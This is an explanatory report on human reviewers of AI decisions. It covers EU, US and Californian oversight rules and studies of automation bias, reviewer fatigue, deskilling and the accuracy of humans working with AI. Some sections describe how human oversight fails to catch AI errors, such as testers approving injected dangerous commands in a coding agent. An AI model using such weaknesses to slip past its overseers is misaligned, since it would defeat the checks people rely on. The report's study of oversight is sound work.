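# Human reviewers of AI decisions: whether multiple reviewers and reviewer audits reduce error

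## What is human review of AI decisions, and what do the rules require?

Human review of AI decisions means that a person checks an AI system's conclusion about a case and has the power to change it. Banks, welfare offices, hospitals and police forces use some form of it, and a growing number of laws require it.

A loan application shows the usual steps. A woman asks a bank for 10,000 euros. The bank's AI system processes her income, debts and payment history and estimates her chance of default at 14 percent. It recommends refusal because the bank's limit is 10 percent. A loan officer then receives the recommendation, along with the score, a short list of the factors behind it and the applicant's file. The officer finds proof in the file that she paid off one of the listed debts last spring. The officer can refuse the loan as recommended or approve it, and the bank then writes to her with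 the decision. If the bank refuses, she may have a right to appeal, in which case another employee reviews the same file.

The loan officer is a human reviewer, a person who sees an AI system's output on a case and can accept or change it. Changing it is called an override. The officer can make two kinds of error: letting a mistaken refusal stand, which is a miss, or turning a correct refusal into an approval, which is a wrongful override. An official who checks AI-generated fraud flags on benefit claims can make the same errors. There, a miss costs an innocent claimant their payments, and a wrongful override costs the public money.

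### What it means to reduce error

Both errors count, and a reviewer who overrides more readily will tend to correct more of the AI's mistakes but also wrongly change more of its correct outputs. As an invented example, suppose the bank's system handles 1,000 applications and gets 100 wrong. The reviewer corrects 40 of those and misses 60, but also wrongly changes 30 of the 900 correct outputs. The bank ends up with 90 wrong decisions, down from 100. Now suppose the bank buys a better system that gets only 20 in 1,000 wrong, and the reviewer corrects errors and changes correct outputs at the same rates as before. The reviewer corrects 8 errors, misses 12 and wrongly changes about 33 correct outputs. That makes 45 wrong decisions, more than twice as many as the AI would have made alone.

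For yes-or-no decisions, let *e* be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, *m* the share of those errors that the reviewer misses, and *w* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The final error rate is *em* + (1 − *e*)*w*. Review has a lower error rate than the AI alone only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce, meaning *e*(1 − *m*) is larger than (1 − *e*)*w*. This becomes harder as the AI gets more accurate.

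The claim that human review "reduces error" therefore means little without a stated comparison. A bank deciding whether to keep its reviewers needs to compare the AI plus a reviewer with the AI alone, while a bank deciding whether to adopt the AI needs to compare the combination with its loan officers working without it. The two comparisons can give opposite answers. If officers working alone got 150 of 1,000 applications wrong, the better AI plus a reviewer, with 45 errors, would do much better than the officers but a good deal worse than the AI alone, with 20. A second reviewer should be compared with one reviewer using the same AI on the same kind of cases, ideally with the same total working time, because the bank could instead have given the first reviewer twice as long.

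Counting errors also treats them all as equally serious. A bank may prefer refusing three good customers to losing the money on one large loan, but those customers will disagree.

Bias is error that leans one way, as when an officer overturns refusals more readily for applicants from one part of town than for others with the same finances. Noise is unwanted variation, as when two officers reach different answers on similar files, or one officer is stricter on Monday morning than on Friday afternoon. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice, or to rely on its lack of a warning, despite other available evidence. The officer shows automation bias by signing the refusal because the score is 14 percent, despite having proof that the debt was repaid.

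In a blinded review, a second reviewer decides without knowing the first reviewer's decision. In a primed check, the second reviewer already knows it, as when a supervisor countersigns a file. Independence is a stricter condition than blinding, because it requires that one reviewer's mistakes not help predict the other's. Even two officers who have never met may not be independent if they had the same training or both saw the same AI score before opening the file. Their errors are then correlated, meaning they err on the same cases more often than chance would predict. If the two reviewers disagree, a third person or a panel may decide, which is called arbitration.

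### The EU AI Act

In November 2026 the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He was referring to AI that improves itself, not to AI that makes decisions about individual loans. The most detailed duties for individual decisions are in the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Its main obligations on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, which are either systems for uses listed in Annex III or AI in products, such as medical devices, that fall under the safety laws in Annex I. Annex III covers AI used in credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so the bank's system would count as high-risk.

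Article 14 deals with human oversight. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider of a high-risk system (usually its developer) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must also supply it in such a way that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Article mentions by name;
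- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

All of this applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting.

On automation bias, Article 14 requires only that overseers be in a position to "remain aware" of it. It does not require anyone to test whether awareness helps the reviewers of a particular system resist the bias. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must give its overseers enough training, authority and support, according to *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. All these provisions rest on the assumption that a suitable person in a suitable position can do the job, which the scholar Ben Green has challenged.

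### Two people for a biometric match

Only Article 14(5) makes a second reviewer compulsory. It covers remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act or decide based on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

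Since both people have to confirm a match, either one can reject it. That should reduce misses, because a false match has to get past two people, but increase wrongful overrides, because one mistaken objection is enough to discard a true match. This seems a sensible trade-off for face matches, given the harm a false one can do to the person concerned. If the system fails to recognise someone who is in the database, Article 14(5) does not require anyone to check, because there is no identification to verify.

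Article 14 does not define "separately". A strict reading would require blinded review, in which each person compares the images without knowing what the other concluded. A loose reading would let the second person click "confirm" with the first person's answer on the screen. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is closer to the loose reading. It allows the two people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system, and it may be enough for the system to log their separate verifications automatically. Even on the strict reading, both people would start from the match that the AI proposed, so the rule cannot guarantee full independence.

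The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A national legislature can therefore remove the second reviewer in all of these fields, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. Police forces can still choose to keep a second reviewer. In the United States, a local policy requires Detroit's police to have a second examiner for face recognition leads.

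Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. The duties for Annex III systems, including the two-person check, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Legislators said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were running late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

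Older systems get further relief. If the bank puts its credit system into service before December 2027, Article 14 will apply only if the system's design later changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the relief is temporary, and providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A public body could therefore keep using its current face recognition system for more than three years from now before the two-person check applies.

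### Rules that fall away when a person is involved

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, for which one human is enough, express their point of view and contest the decision.

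Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not apply if a loan officer really decides. European data protection authorities have said in guidelines that token human involvement is not enough to avoid the article, and that the person needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this exception further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score.

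California has a similar exemption for decisions with human involvement, and defines it more exactly. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) govern businesses that use "automated decisionmaking technology" for significant decisions about consumers, such as hiring or admission to a course of study. Businesses that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. A tool counts only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Substantial replacement means that the business uses the tool's output to decide "without human involvement". For involvement to count, the human reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

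Lawyers writing in the National Law Review call this the "human involvement" exception and point out that it spares a company the compliance work. A business therefore has a financial reason to have a person review the AI's decisions, whether or not that person improves them. The test concerns what the reviewer knows, does and is allowed to do, so a reviewer who studied every file for a year and agreed with the AI every time could pass it.

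The stricter draft rules that the California Privacy Protection Agency proposed in November 2024 also covered tools whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, which would describe a great many reviewed decisions. The final definition leaves those decisions out. The agency also deleted language about evaluating the need for human involvement from the rules on risk assessments, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*.

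For tools that do count, consumers can generally opt out. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets consumers appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Again, the rules require only one reviewer, who must consider whatever the consumer sends in.

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, which has no such exemption. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, by OMB director Russell Vought (2025), defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on, among other things, people's rights, safety or access to government services. The definition applies whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an agency cannot exempt a fraud-flagging system merely by having an official sign off on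 the flags.

Agencies had until April 2026 to document minimum practices for such systems, and must stop using any system that doesn't meet them. The practices include testing before deployment, suitable human oversight and, "when appropriate", timely human review and a chance to appeal for people harmed by a decision. Small pilot programmes are exempt under certain conditions, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if the officer finds in writing that it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of it.

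### Who must count the reviewers' errors

| Rule | More than one reviewer? | Must anyone measure the reviewers? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(1)–(4) | No | No | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Yes, at least two, with exceptions | No | 2 December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | No | May 2018 |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | No | In part: periodic "assessment" of operators | April 2026 |
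| California's regulations | No | No | 1 January 2027 |

The federal memorandum comes closest to requiring agencies to measure how well reviewers perform. Agencies must ensure "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight" for the people who interpret and act on the AI's output. An agency could comply by testing its officials on cases with known answers and recording how often they miss the AI's errors or wrongly override it. It could probably also comply by giving a short quiz at the end of a training course, since the memorandum doesn't specify an error rate, test or pass mark.

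The word "effectively" in Article 14(1) of the AI Act might one day play a similar role, if a regulator or court took it to require evidence that the oversight catches errors. For remote biometric identification, some of the data will exist, because Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log which people verified each result. A deployer could combine those logs with later findings about who the people in the images were to work out how often each reviewer let a false match through, but the Act does not require this.

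## Why do reviewers miss an automated system's mistakes?

The loan officer who finds proof that the debt was repaid has the evidence to catch the AI's mistake, but in experiments, people in that position often let such mistakes through. The causes vary by setting, and fixing one may not fix the others.

### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Psychologists divide the errors that automation bias causes into commission errors (acting on bad advice) and omission errors (failing to act because no warning came). Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in an experiment published in 1999. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a final report to NASA.

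The participants were 80 undergraduates, not pilots. Each used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target in a simple flight simulator while watching four gauges and a map for events that called for a button press. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events, and for another 6 it recommended a response that the gauges or map contradicted. The experimenters warned the students that the aid could be wrong and told them that the instruments were always right.

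Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events (41 percent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 percent). When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65 percent of the time, and all but one student followed at least one wrong instruction.

Blind faith in the aid doesn't explain these results, because the students on average thought it announced 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent. Students who thought it gave more wrong instructions did make somewhat fewer errors of both kinds, and those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more.

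The students with the aid still did better overall, getting about 89 of 100 events right, compared with 84 for the students without it. But they would have got 88 right by always following the aid. They corrected between five and six of its 12 errors but got about five of the other 88 events wrong, so their review barely improved on the aid's accuracy.

Trained pilots made the same kind of mistake in separate simulator studies, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). In one study, the cockpit's warning system gave a false engine fire warning. The pilots had been told during preparation that they could check five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

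In the best-known experiment with doctors, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

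| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

These numbers exaggerate the harm. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the gap between the columns reflects both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. A rating in the wrong category also does not necessarily mean a missed cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the radiologists used a simulated product, so the figures do not apply directly to practice.

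Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked 10 readers from the UK's National Health Service (NHS) to examine 60 breast screening cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The AI had failed to mark a cancer in 14 of the cases. The median reader detected 71 percent of those cancers without the AI and 39 percent with it. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases when readers used the AI.

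False alarms had the opposite effect. In 14 other cases where the AI had marked something harmless, readers correctly cleared 39 percent with the AI, up from 21 percent without it. The AI attached a suspicion score to each mark, and low scores may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces a normal case in which the marks scored only 10 to 35 percent and the number of readers who wrongly flagged something fell from six to two.

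This pilot study had only ten readers, and its AI was wrong in nearly half the cases, so the results cannot be used to estimate the harm in everyday screening. All the readers used the AI in the second round, so other changes between the rounds could have contributed to the fall from 71 to 39 percent. That fall is still large, and it occurred among experienced screeners using a real product.

Experience seems to protect reviewers better against an AI's false alarms than against its failures to flag something. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63 percent of readings without AI and 23 percent with it. For very experienced readers, the figure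 was 63 percent both times. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

When the system mistakenly recommends refusing a loan, the bank's loan officer sees a score and reasons that can be checked against the file. If the bank sends only refusals for review, the officer never sees a mistaken approval. Fraud screening is similar, because officials see the claims that the system flags and have little reason to open the rest.

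### Attention that goes elsewhere

One reason reviewers miss mistakes is complacency, which in automation research means watching a system less closely than it needs because it usually works. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that it appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Reviewers, too, usually have other work to do.

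In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers in a flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability alternated between high and low. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of the failures.

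On this view, complacency is partly a reasonable way to divide limited attention. An officer with forty files to finish by five o'clock who skims the kinds of files the AI has rarely got wrong is putting effort where it seems most useful. But the officer's sense of where the AI is reliable comes only from the errors they noticed.

Competing tasks can't fully explain the missed mistakes, though. Skitka's students who had the aid steered no better than those who didn't, and they should have steered better if they had stopped watching the gauges to concentrate on the joystick.

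An aid can also improve a person's work by directing their attention. In an eye-tracking study by Jessie Gommers and colleagues, radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas the AI flagged and less on the rest of the breast (AuntMinnie, *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*). They also detected cancers more accurately, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). But when the AI misses a cancer, a reader who spends less time on the unflagged areas is less likely to find it, as happened to the NHS readers.

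### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In a 2005 study in *Nature* by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers searched for tools among other objects in images made to resemble luggage X-rays. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did.

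People who almost never find what they are searching for learn to stop looking sooner and to require stronger evidence before reporting a find. Based on later experiments, Wolfe's group attributed most of the effect to the stricter standard of evidence. That standard increases misses but reduces false alarms, so it changes the balance of errors more than the searcher's ability to distinguish targets from other objects.

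In AI review, the rare targets are the AI's errors, and they become rarer as the AI improves. The earlier bank example assumed that the loan officer would miss 60 percent of the AI's mistakes whether it made 100 or 20 of them in 1,000 applications. Suppose instead that the officer grows used to good recommendations and misses 80 percent of the 20 mistakes. The officer also objects less often, and wrongly changes 1 percent of the correct outputs instead of about 3 percent. The officer then corrects 4 errors and introduces about 10. The bank ends up with about 26 wrong decisions, which is fewer than the 45 in the earlier example but more than the 20 it would get from the AI alone.

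Nobody has measured how far the luggage result applies to loan files, where a reviewer reads and compares facts instead of scanning a picture. Reader studies cannot easily tell us either, because researchers fill them with the cases they want to study. Even Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), who examined this problem in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, gave radiologists a set in which half of the women had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in ordinary screening. The AI in Dratsch's experiment was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. People who see that many errors have more reason to be suspicious than a reviewer whose system is wrong once a week, so such experiments may well understate how often real reviewers miss mistakes.

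### Long sessions

The largest test of people approving an AI's actions comes from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In manual mode, the agent asks the user's permission before it runs many of its commands. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but they reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for its work.

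An approval rate of 97 percent doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Once per session, the experimenters replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

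The setup may explain some of this. The testers worked in a test environment, where a destructive command would not have damaged anything of their own. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was replacing the permission requests with an automated check. Even so, a few distracted testers are unlikely to account for a miss rate of 83 percent among people who had only just started.

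The fall from 17 to 5 percent could equally be due to fatigue or habit. After fifty harmless requests in a row, a person comes to expect the next one to be harmless, so the rarity effect grows over an afternoon. Many users also stop reviewing altogether. According to Anthropic, 62 percent have at some point turned the permission requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

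A much larger test of fatigue, in breast screening, had a different result. In England two readers examine each woman's mammograms, normally going through a batch in the same order. If readers tire towards the end of a batch, both will perform worst on the same women's mammograms. The CO-OPS trial, published in 2016, tested a simple fix by having the second reader work through the batch in reverse. Among almost 1.2 million women at 46 screening centres, readers detected cancer in 0.88 percent with the reversed order and 0.87 percent with the usual one, a difference well within chance.

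Reversing the order may have done nothing because these readers didn't get worse at finding cancers as a batch went on. In a 2024 analysis of the trial's data, Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reported no significant drop in the share of cancers the 360 readers detected over a batch. The readers also became faster and raised fewer false alarms.

CO-OPS is far stronger evidence than the coding experiment because it followed professionals doing their normal work with real patients. But those professionals had chosen a job that consists of looking for rare cancers, and most of them read in batches short enough to finish in one sitting. A programmer who has to approve the fifty-first command is trying to get something else done. Before spending money on rotas, an organisation could compare its reviewers' misses early and late in a shift to see whether they are more like the cancer readers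 or the programmer.

### Skills that fade

A reviewer can also become worse at the underlying task. In 2025 a team led by Krzysztof Budzyń published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after.

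The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience was not the cause. But the researchers did not assign patients at random to the two periods, so something else may have changed. Doctors could, for example, have kept the AI for the patients they thought more likely to have adenomas. A skill built up over thousands of examinations also seems unlikely to have disappeared within three months. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the highlight, in which case the ability might come back quickly once they knew the AI was off.

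Either explanation is bad for human review, because a reviewer who has stopped looking independently has nothing to compare the AI's answer with. But the study did not measure this directly, since it counted what doctors found with the AI switched off, not how many of the AI's misses they caught with it on. There is no comparable study of loan officers or benefits officials, whose decisions depend more on rules and documents than on visual skill.

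### Errors that reviewers don't recognise

Reviewers miss some mistakes for reasons that have little to do with attention. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in companies' greenhouse gas emissions reports. The researchers had written the suggested figures themselves and modelled the errors on those that a language model had made with the same kind of table. Each person saw ten tables and could accept the figure for each or mark it as wrong. The researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

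Reviewers caught 82 percent of simple slips, such as two swapped digits, and about 77 percent of errors in which the figure came from the wrong row or column. They caught 31 percent of the errors they could spot only by applying the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen. For one table, the AI's figure was correct for a technical reason that few people knew, and 79 percent of reviewers wrongly rejected it.

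Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on a table with a wrong figure and 55 seconds on one with a correct figure, so they weren't rushing past the wrong ones. Half of them could win a 75 pence bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, but this made no difference. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have been doing their best, though they concede that the bonus may have been too small or too hard to win.

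Reviewers need at least as much knowledge to catch an AI's most serious errors as they would to do the work themselves. A loan officer can spot a misplaced decimal point in an applicant's income without knowing much about lending. But the officer needs to know what the bank counts as income, and why, to notice that the system has treated a one-off redundancy payment as salary.

Beck and colleagues also found that attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Participants who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they wrongly rejected more correct figures. Scepticism helped because four of the seven figures were wrong. If the AI were wrong only once in fifty cases, the same sceptics might do worse than the enthusiasts, because nearly all of their extra objections would be mistaken.

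### Warnings and training

The EU's AI Act relies on awareness of automation bias. Skitka's team tested awareness in a second experiment, with 144 students on the same simulator. The team told some students that they *could* check the aid's instructions against the instruments, and others that they *must*. It gave a third group a short lesson on commission and omission errors and how to avoid them, and also told them to check everything.

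Students in the first group followed an average of 3.84 of 6 wrong instructions. Those who had the lesson followed 2.59, about a third fewer. Students who were told to check everything but didn't have the lesson followed 3.31, which was not reliably different from the first group. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" next to each instruction on the screen, but it had no effect. Nothing the experimenters tried reduced omission errors.

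So a lesson on automation bias is cheap and helps somewhat, but it doesn't help reviewers catch problems the AI fails to flag, which did the most damage in the NHS study. The experiment also took place in a single session, so it didn't test whether the lesson would still work months later, after the reviewer had seen thousands of correct outputs.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also criticize the Act for making the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias. The bias arises at the deployer, which decides who reviews the outputs and under what conditions. For example, a software company can put a paragraph about automation bias in the bank's manual, but it cannot control how many files the bank gives each officer.

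Specific warnings may work better than general ones. *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* (Spichak, 2024) describes an experiment in which 93 people chose between job candidates with the help of an automated suitability score. Telling them about the system's error rates and biases led them to choose suitable candidates more often. Showing ratings on several factors instead of a single overall score also helped, but reminding participants that they were responsible for the final decision did not. A bank could easily copy the first two measures if it knows its system's error rate for the kinds of applicants it has.

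Training can also reduce the misses that happen because targets are rare. Wolfe's group found in 2007 that volunteers missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of practice in which targets were common and feedback was immediate. The practice takes time, and people who become readier to report a target also raise more false alarms.

### Deciding first and slowing down

One way to limit the AI's influence is to hide its answer until the reviewer has decided. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar designs with 199 people who were choosing ingredient swaps to make meals healthier. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs led people to follow wrong suggestions less often than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but did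 not eliminate the problem. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard. People also most disliked the designs that worked best, which matters if reviewers have to use a system all day.

In a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Deciding first should therefore prevent some misses but cause some wrongful overrides, and whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how accurate the AI is. The radiologists did not take noticeably longer when they decided first. A loan officer probably would, because they would have to work through the whole file before seeing the recommendation, and the bank may have bought the AI to avoid that work.

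Explanations don't reliably help reviewers catch an AI's mistakes. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced their overreliance on the AI when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze from scratch. By that standard, "debt of 4,000 euros, from a credit report dated 3 February" is a better explanation for a loan refusal than "high debt", because the officer can compare it with the receipt in the file.

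### Changing what the reviewer sees and does

Reviewers can miss more errors when correcting one takes even a little extra work. Half of the participants in *Bias in the Loop* had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked the AI's as wrong. They corrected the AI less often and missed more errors than the other half, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Accuracy was 68 percent with the requirement and 66 percent without it, and the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues accounted for the participants' characteristics.

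Many organisations ask for a written reason only when a reviewer disagrees with the AI. This is likely to have the same effect, which an organisation may even want if its AI is very accurate. An organisation more worried about missed mistakes could ask for a reason whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees, or not ask for one at all.

Developers can also change how often the AI flags a possible problem. The NHS readers handled the AI's false alarms better than its missed cancers, so the researchers recommend setting AI systems to miss as few cancers as possible. But more marks take longer to review, and AuntMinnie reports that the median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for cases with four or more. In a benefits office, more flags would also put more innocent claimants under investigation, so the same advice may be wrong there.

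The opposite approach is to withhold the AI's advice where it tends to be wrong. Spichak describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. Their accuracy rose from 87.2 percent alone to 96.4 percent with an AI, and automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining mistakes. The researchers then used the pattern of the AI's errors to adjust the system so that it had fewer chances to mislead the clinicians. Reviewers don't have to pay closer attention under this approach, but the developer must know in advance which cases the AI is likely to get wrong, and reviewers would have to understand that a case without AI advice may still have a problem.

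## Does one human reviewer make an AI's decisions more accurate or fairer?

Most experiments find that people decide better with an AI's advice than without it. But when the AI decides better than the person, adding the person usually makes its decisions worse. Results from courts and public agencies vary more, partly because some reviewers know things about a case that the AI doesn't.

### People, AI and the two together

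*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured how well people and an AI did a task separately and together. In over 95 percent of the combinations, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, as the bank's loan officer does. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, which produces text or images, and draws on 420 mostly newer papers.

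The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the researchers converted every comparison to one scale, Hedges' *g*. It divides the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is medium. A positive number means the person and the AI did better together.

| Person with AI, compared with | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 |
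|---|---|---|
| the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| the person alone or the AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The negative averages in the second row combine two opposite results. In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but much worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (*g* = −0.54).

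Using the same experimental design for two tasks, one group of researchers found that people working with an AI were less accurate than the AI alone on one task and more accurate on the other. When telling fake hotel reviews from real ones, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone again 73 percent, and people with the AI 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer over the AI's.

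The losses came from tasks in which people chose between set options, which is what most human reviewers do. On tasks such as writing, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, but the gain could have been due to chance. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no reliable difference in the 2024 analysis. In the 2026 analysis, AI help improved on people's solo performance more when the AI's output came with an explanation, but the researchers warn that other features of those experiments could be responsible.

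*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its experiments from 2022 and 2023. That gave some reason to hope that the losses would fade, but the 2026 result gives little support to that hope. However, only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 analysis include the AI working alone, and AI agents did the searching and data extraction, with the researchers checking 30 papers at each stage.

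Both analyses also set a demanding standard, because they compare the human and AI together with whichever did better alone. An organisation often doesn't know beforehand which that will be, and picking the better one afterwards counts any good luck it had as skill. Still, a bank that has measured both and found its AI clearly better should expect a reviewer to make its decisions somewhat less accurate, unless the reviewer contributes something the AI lacks.

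### Judges who overrule a risk score

The largest body of evidence on overrides in real cases comes from American courts. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges who handled 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12 percent of the release recommendations and 54 percent of the detention recommendations.

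A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one, even if both are equally good at telling who is risky. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of 100 defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80 with the lowest risk scores.

The judge had detained some of those 80, so nobody could observe how they would have behaved if released, which is known as the selective labels problem. The researchers used other judges' cases to get around this. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The behaviour of the people they released indicates how the whole group would have behaved.

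The judges' overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 percent of the judges did worse than it and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random.

These results depend on what counts as an error. The law in that city allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who released a risky defendant out of sympathy made an error under that law. Other decisions have more than one legitimate aim.

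In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied criminal sentencing in Virginia, where judges receive a risk score for people convicted of certain crimes. The scores changed sentences but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. In an earlier version of the study (2019), they reported that judges diverted fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders whom the tool recommended for an alternative to jail or prison.

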